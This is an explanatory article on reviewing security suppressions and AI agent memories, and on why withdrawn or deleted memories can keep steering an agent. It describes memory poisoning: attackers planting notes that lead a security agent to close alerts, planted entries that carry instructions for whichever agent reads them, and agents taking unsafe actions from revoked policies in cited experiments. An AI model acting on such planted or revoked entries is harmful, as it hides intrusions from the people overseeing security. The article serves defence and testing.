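Automatically removing an entry when nobody answers the review request suits suppressions and agent memories, since at worst this usually leads to a repeated investigation. For firewall rules and antivirus exclusions, it would be safer to pass the unanswered request to a second named person, and to disable the entry at a planned time if that person doesn't answer either. Disabling an entry before deleting it makes mistakes easier to reverse. In Okta's identity software, for example, reviewers can restore access they have revoked until the review closes, according to Okta's *Security access reviews*.

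A threat of removal can also encourage careless approval. A manager who has 80 requests and an hour before the deadline may approve them all to avoid an outage. Baumer and colleagues suggest looking for reviewers who decide unusually fast or give every request the same answer, and asking someone else to check their decisions. Blanket approval can be correct, so they advise against automatically discarding such results.

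### Risk, evidence and missing owners

Reviewers could check dangerous entries more often than the rest. Suppose a tenth of the 1,040 entries are broad, such as one covering every program on FS-02. Reviewing those every month and the others once a year would take about 182 hours a year, compared with 173 for reviewing everything twice a year. If each review caught 30% of bad entries, a broad bad entry would last 85 days on average instead of 510, but a narrow one would last almost three years.

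The effect of the new schedule depends on how much more harm broad entries do than narrow ones. If bad entries are equally common in both groups and a bad broad entry causes 100 times as much harm per day as a bad narrow one, the new schedule cuts total expected harm by about two-thirds. If it causes only ten times as much, the total rises slightly. An attacker who knew the schedule could also plant a narrow entry and expect nobody to review it for a year, so the team should add a random sample of narrow entries to each monthly review.

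Hit counts can help reviewers decide where to look, but a high count doesn't show that an entry is safe. Five randomly chosen alerts that a suppression has hidden since the last review would be more informative. The original reason for an entry helps mainly with stale entries, since an attacker can invent a reason for a planted one. Extra information takes time to read, and specialists told Baumer and colleagues that too much detail can obscure the overall picture.

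Asking reviewers to justify their decisions in writing may not help much. One specialist described a company that required a note for every access right, and one reviewer there typed question marks in every field.

Removing entries whose owner has left would clear a large group without reviewers having to judge them. If 15% of staff leave each year and every entry has one owner, about 150 of the 1,040 entries would lack an owner after two years. But an entry can still be valid after its owner leaves, since the backup program keeps running. The software could offer the entry to whoever now manages FS-02 and disable it if that person doesn't accept it within, say, two weeks. This wouldn't catch an entry that an attacker created in a current employee's name.

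### Letting an AI agent do the review

An AI agent could review 1,040 entries much faster than a person, but there is little evidence yet of how well it would judge them. Kern (2026) writes in *Contributions to Data Quality in IAM* that, to his knowledge, researchers had not yet tried language models for this kind of work.

An AI agent that learned from a company's past reviews could learn to approve almost everything, as Groll and his co-workers' software did at first. The software trained a simple model on each reviewer's past decisions, then had the other reviewers' models vote on whether to keep each approval. They voted to keep almost all of them, because nearly all of the decisions they had learned from were approvals. The method worked only after the researchers gave more weight to models trained on decisions about similar employees and permissions.

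An agent could also prepare a recommendation and leave the decision to a person. Baumer and colleagues regrouped the students' decisions by whether the preselected answer was correct, which gives some idea of how much the person would add. When it was correct, 17.8% of the rights that students kept were excessive, compared with 23.8% when it was wrong. Students often overruled bad advice, but they also made many mistakes when the advice was good. An AI agent's written explanation might sway people more than a preselected button did.

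The reviewing agent must not use the memory it is judging. If the agent that wrote the backup note also reviews it, its memory system may retrieve the note and the summary based on it, making the review circular. The reviewing agent should therefore start with an empty memory and receive the entry as a claim to test, with evidence from systems the note doesn't affect. Even then, a planted entry might contain instructions for whichever agent reads it.

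Using a different model for the review would reduce the risk that both agents misread the evidence in the same way, though two models can still share a weakness. The result of the review also shouldn't go into the working agent's memory as an ordinary fact, because a sentence such as "reviewed and confirmed as benign" would be a new derived entry that sounds more authoritative than the original.

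A cautious arrangement would let the agent disable suppressions and memories or send them to a person for review, but not renew the riskiest ones on its own. An attacker who fooled the agent could then bring back false alerts, which would be a nuisance, but couldn't renew a planted entry that covers every program on FS-02.

### Questions that only people can settle

People can question why an entry exists and who wrote it. This is a better reason for periodic review than finding bad entries quickly, which the figures above do little to support. A timer would remove the backup note on day 30, and an automated check could confirm that the file hasn't changed, but neither could establish whether anyone at the company had agreed to leave those alerts unread. A reviewer could ask the analyst named on the entry. If the analyst doesn't remember it, the reviewer has reason to look for an intruder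 as well as delete the entry.

A review can also reveal why bad entries keep appearing. According to Groll, the company's staff particularly valued the finding about the two former employees because it exposed a failure to pass on information about people who leave. Fixing that failure could prevent many later mistakes, whereas an expiry date would have removed the two employees' access without revealing the problem.

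These questions take time, so it makes sense to ask them when there is a specific reason for doubt. If the security team discovers that an intruder was in the network for three weeks, it could review the 30 or so entries created in that period in about two and a half hours, even at five minutes each. It could also review every entry that mentions a product the company has just retired. The first kind of review requires each entry to have a creation date, which the backup note lacks.

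## Whether an expired or withdrawn entry stops working

Suppose the analyst named on the backup note doesn't remember it, and the security team withdraws the note. Withdrawing it protects the company only if the agent then stops closing alerts about backup.exe. In several memory systems, an entry can still reach the agent after someone has withdrawn it or its end date has passed.

### Deletion, revocation, downranking and derived entries

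A memory system can respond to a withdrawal in several ways, and each can fail differently.

| Action | What happens to the backup note | How the note can still affect the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The system erases it | Through a copy, a summary or a restored backup |
| Revocation | The system marks it invalid, and may keep it | If searches ignore the mark |
| Downranking | It stays valid but appears lower in search results | If few other entries match better |
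| Removal of derived entries | The system also erases or rebuilds entries based on it | Through derived entries that nobody tracked |

Users can easily mistake a downvoted memory for a deleted one. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, can use GitHub's Copilot Memory. If a developer asks the agent to forget a memory stored in the cloud, the agent downvotes it but doesn't delete it, according to VS Code's documentation. To delete it permanently, the developer has to use GitHub's settings, and for facts about a repository this requires administrator access. The documentation doesn't explain how a downvote affects later searches.

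Downranking gives the weakest protection. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, points out that a downranked record is still stored and the right query can retrieve it. An alert that names backup.exe and FS-02 would be the right query for the backup note.

Even deletion can leave text behind. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) reports that Mem0 version 2.2.1 writes a deleted memory's old text into a history table. Deleted rows can also remain in unused parts of a database file and in backups. This is mainly a privacy problem, because an agent's normal searches probably don't reach the leftover text. But if someone restores an old backup, a deleted entry could take effect again.

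### Why systems keep invalid entries

Suppose investigators discover in August that an intruder was using FS-02 in April. They will want to know why the agent closed the alerts. If the team erased the note in June, the investigators may find a series of "benign" verdicts with no explanation. A revoked copy of the note, with its dates, would show what the agent relied on and which closed alerts to reopen.

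Keeping such copies is safe only if every ordinary search leaves them out. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every version of a memory and tags the active one. Ordinary searches leave out the withdrawn versions, but an auditor can ask for them explicitly.

### Revoked policies in five memory systems

*Revoked but Still Authoritative* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) tests whether five memory systems keep revoked entries away from the agent. The researchers put an old policy and its replacement into each system's memory. In one scenario, the old policy lets a single reviewer approve a software release, and the new one forbids it. The researchers then asked an ordinary question and gave the search results to an agent, which had to choose between a safe action and the unsafe one that the old policy allowed. They ran ten trials for each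 combination of nine scenarios and nine models from six companies, for a total of 810 trials per configuration.

The researchers loaded the policies in two ways. In the direct method, they wrote both records in the system's own format, marking the old one as revoked where the system supported this. In the indirect method, they supplied ordinary text and the system had to infer that one policy had replaced the other, which no system did reliably.

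| Memory system | Revocations recorded from ordinary text | How revocation failed |
|---|---|---|
| cognee, langmem and Mem0 | 0 of 9 scenarios | The system never recorded it |
| Zep | 6 of 9 | The system recorded it but didn't show the mark to the application |
| Graphiti | 4 of 9 | The application could see the mark, but the default search ignored it |

With the direct method, cognee and langmem deleted the old policy, and Mem0's default filter hid it. Graphiti returned the old policy every time, as did Mem0 with its default filter switched off. Across these two configurations, agents took the unsafe action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%).

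That figure therefore doesn't describe Mem0's default configuration. Agents took the unsafe action in none of the 810 trials with the default filter on, and in 341 with it off. Mem0's weakness in normal use is that it may never record the revocation, in which case the filter has nothing to remove.

The old policy ranked above its replacement in every scenario. Shen and colleagues attribute this to the old policy's wording, which tended to be more absolute. They wrote the policies themselves, so real ones might rank differently.

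The models' unsafe rates ranged from 15% for Grok-4-Fast to 60% for Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the more capable models weren't consistently safer. Agents took the unsafe action in 81% of trials when their instructions didn't mention it, and in 12.9% when an explicit rule prohibited it. The two sets of trials used different scenarios, so the rule may not explain the whole difference. The 81% figure is more worrying because a security agent's instructions are unlikely to mention backup.exe.

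The indirect method usually did less harm. Without any defence, agents took the unsafe action in about 10% of trials with Graphiti and 5% with cognee. These rates may be lower because the stored text sometimes still mentioned that the new policy replaced the old one. With Zep, the rate was about 45%.

### Where to block a revoked entry

Shen and colleagues tried several defences on the two configurations that returned revoked policies.

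| Defence | Unsafe trials |
|---|---|
| None | 43.1% |
| An instruction to disregard superseded facts | 37.2% |
| An output filter that checks the agent's chosen action | 18.1% |
| A store filter that removes revoked records before the agent reads them | 0% |

The instruction had little effect because the agent couldn't tell which policy to disregard. It saw the text of both, without dates or revocation marks. The output filter worked better, but the researchers had given it the text of the revoked policies, which a real product might not have.

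The store filter has to cover every search, including those by agents that review other agents' work. In another test, three agents shared one Graphiti memory. In 341 of the 354 runs where the first agent took the unsafe action, a reviewing agent, which searched with its own question, chose the same action. Its search had returned the same revoked policy. Filtering all three agents' searches reduced the unsafe rate to zero.

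A store filter can't work if the system hides or never records the mark. For these cases, Shen and colleagues built a guard, a program that checks search results before the agent receives them. It first withholds anything marked as revoked. It then looks for pairs of entries that concern the same subject but contradict each other, and withholds the older one. To decide whether two entries share a subject, it calculates:

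overlap = content words in both entries / content words in the shorter entry

The overlap must be at least 0.45, and the entries must also contain opposite terms, entirely different numbers, or a different number of negations. Suppose the team adds the note "do not close backup.exe alerts; program retired". Three of its five content words (close, backup.exe and alerts) also appear in the old note, so the overlap is 0.6. Only the new note contains a "not", so the guard would treat the two as contradictory.

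When an earlier version of the guard couldn't determine which of two contradictory entries was older, it relied on their order in the search results, which reflects relevance rather than age. With one memory system that supplied no dates or marks, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, which raised the unsafe rate from 0% to 100%. The current version keeps both entries and reports the conflict if it can't determine which is older.

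With policies loaded as ordinary text, the defence wrongly withheld 22 of the 132 current records that the searches returned. It eliminated unsafe actions on Mem0, but on Zep it caught only 4 of 14 revoked records, and unsafe actions fell only from 364 to 315 of 810. On cognee and Graphiti, it did slightly worse than no defence.

The tests also always included a replacement policy. If the team withdrew the backup note without writing a new one, and the system didn't record the withdrawal, the guard would have nothing to compare the old note with.

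### Replacing facts by rule

Another approach is to retire an old fact as soon as a new one arrives. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) describes MemStrata, which splits suitable facts into a subject, a relation and a value. For example, the subject could be FS-02, the relation "backup program" and the value backup.exe. If someone records a different backup program for FS-02, a fixed rule marks the old fact as no longer valid and links that fact to its replacement. The old fact stays in the records, but ordinary searches leave it out.

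The rule doesn't depend on how similar two sentences look, because similarity is a poor way to tell contradictions from duplicates. In Yadav's sample, contradictory facts had an average similarity of 0.81 and duplicates 0.80. This makes sense, because changing one number in a sentence alters it less than rephrasing it does.

Yadav compared MemStrata with ordinary similarity search on four sets of 20 to 30 changed facts. When the model had to answer, it gave the old value in 15% to 40% of cases with ordinary search and in 0% to 3% with MemStrata. But Yadav developed MemStrata, and the test facts followed simple templates. The rule replaced about 97% of the old facts in these tests, but the step that extracts facts worked only about 44% of the time on messier text.

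The rule also assumes that each relation has only one value and that the newest is correct. If FS-02 ran two legitimate backup programs, recording the second would retire the first. An attacker could also retire a correct fact by planting a newer one, so the system should check who is allowed to replace an entry.

### End dates lost when the agent writes

An expiry date works only if the agent stores it. In the supplier example from Chen and colleagues, the agent saved the payment details on May 30 without their end date of June 30, so a search filter on July 13 would have had no date to check.

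A fixed 30-day default expiry would have helped by accident, because the entry would have ended on June 29. But if each use restarted the 30 days, any use after June 13 would have kept the entry active on July 13.

It would be safer to store the end date in a separate field when the agent writes the entry, and to have ordinary software compare it with today's date at every search. The entry would then stop working on time even if the job that deletes expired entries ran late. If the original text contains a phrase like "valid through" but the date field is empty, the software could hold the entry until someone checks it. Keeping the original sentence would also help. MemStrata gives the model the source sentence instead of the shortened fact because this produced better answers.

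### Derived entries

Filtering out a revoked entry doesn't filter out other entries that the agent based on it. Shen and colleagues tested this on Graphiti by recording an agent's unsafe decision in memory and then giving a new agent a related task. When they wrote the decision directly into memory, the new agent took the unsafe action in 71.6% of runs, even with the store filter on. Two tasks later, the rate was 83.1%. The filter had removed the revoked policy, but the record of the decision still counted as current.

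When the decisions instead went through Graphiti's normal process for adding memories, it stored only 43 of 358 and marked 21 of those as superseded. The new agent's unsafe rate with the filter was then 7.5%. A company that deliberately logs every decision in its agent's memory would be closer to the first case.

Summaries cause the same problem. *AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) stored a secret code in an agent's memory, built a summary that repeated it, and deleted the original record. A single question then recovered the code in about two-thirds of cases. The code never appeared in matched runs where the memory had never contained it. When the researchers also removed or rebuilt every summary based on the deleted record, they recovered nothing. Their summaries were word-for-word copies with complete records of their sources, which makes this clean-up easier than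 it would be in most products.

*MEMOREPAIR* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that six memory systems left 69.8% to 94.3% of affected entries available after a source was deleted, corrected or made obsolete by a change to a tool. The paper's method withdraws everything derived from the source, then rebuilds what other evidence still supports. This leaves no affected entries in use, provided that the system has recorded every derivation. But after deletions, the method could rebuild only 22.4% of the candidates for repair in one set of tasks and 5.1% in another. A thorough withdrawal can therefore remove useful memories.

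The agent's past actions may also need correcting. When someone revokes an entry in *MemTX* (2026), the system follows the recorded links to everything derived from it. It holds back the affected summaries, reverses actions where possible, and logs those it can't reverse. In the backup note example, it would reopen the alerts that the agent had closed because of the note.

### Removing bad memories without losing good ones

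Chen and colleagues' benchmark, MemSecBench, measures whether a clean-up removes the malicious memory and keeps the harmless ones. The researchers ran its 310 cases on 24 combinations of agent software, memory system and model. The malicious content persisted in memory in 84.2% of cases. The researchers then asked the agent to check its memory against trusted files and to correct or delete only what was unsafe.

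The agents removed or neutralised the malicious content in 86.3% of the poisoned cases, but they also kept all the harmless memories they were supposed to keep in only 56.1%. Chen and colleagues counted explicitly marking the content invalid as a successful repair, but not lowering its search rank.

Results varied widely even with the same model and memory system. With GPT-5.5 and A-MEM, the clean-up fully succeeded in 93.3% of poisoned cases under the OpenClaw agent software and 24.0% under Hermes. The cause is unclear because each case ran only once per combination, and the software connecting A-MEM to the two agents also differed.

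These agents had to find the bad memory themselves. Withdrawing a known entry by its identifier should be easier. But a security team that asks its agent to "clean up anything suspicious" could lose many valid entries, and the false alerts those entries had suppressed would return.

### A withdrawal test

An operator can test withdrawal on a spare server with an invented program that does nothing harmful:

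1. Give two identical copies of the agent the same starting memory. Add a note to one copy that alerts about the program are benign, and include a made-up job name that appears nowhere else.
2. Trigger the alert several times on both copies. Check that the note changes what the first agent does, and let that agent save its usual summaries.
3. Withdraw the note by the method staff would normally use. To test expiry, let its end date pass instead.
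4. Start a new session and trigger the same alert again. A new session matters because some agents, including Hermes, load memory changes only when a session starts.
5. Compare the two agents' verdicts and searches, and look at which entries the first agent retrieved.
6. Search the first agent's whole memory for the job name, then read its recent summaries for reworded versions.
7. Trigger a few alerts covered by other, valid entries to check that those still work.

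The second agent is a control, like the matched runs in Saleh and colleagues' experiment. Without it, the operator couldn't tell whether the first agent closed an alert because of the withdrawn note or through an ordinary misjudgement.

If the original note comes back in a search, the deletion failed or the search didn't filter out a revoked note. If only a summary comes back, the system has left a derived entry behind. If neither comes back but the agent still skips its usual checks, the operator should look for a cached copy or a second memory store. The test fails if the note still appears in the results, even if the agent's verdict is correct, because another model might act on the note.

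A single run without the old behaviour is weak evidence that the entry has stopped working. If the behaviour remained in 5% of sessions, 20 runs would miss it about 36% of the time, and the operator would need 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. Checking which entries the agent retrieves is quicker, because an entry may appear in many more sessions than it influences. The operator should also repeat the test after restoring a backup and after any change to the memory system's search settings.

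The same approach works for an antivirus exclusion. After removing it, the operator can put a standard harmless test file in the folder it covered and check that the antivirus product detects the file. Repeating the test after the next policy update would show whether a central list has put the exclusion back.
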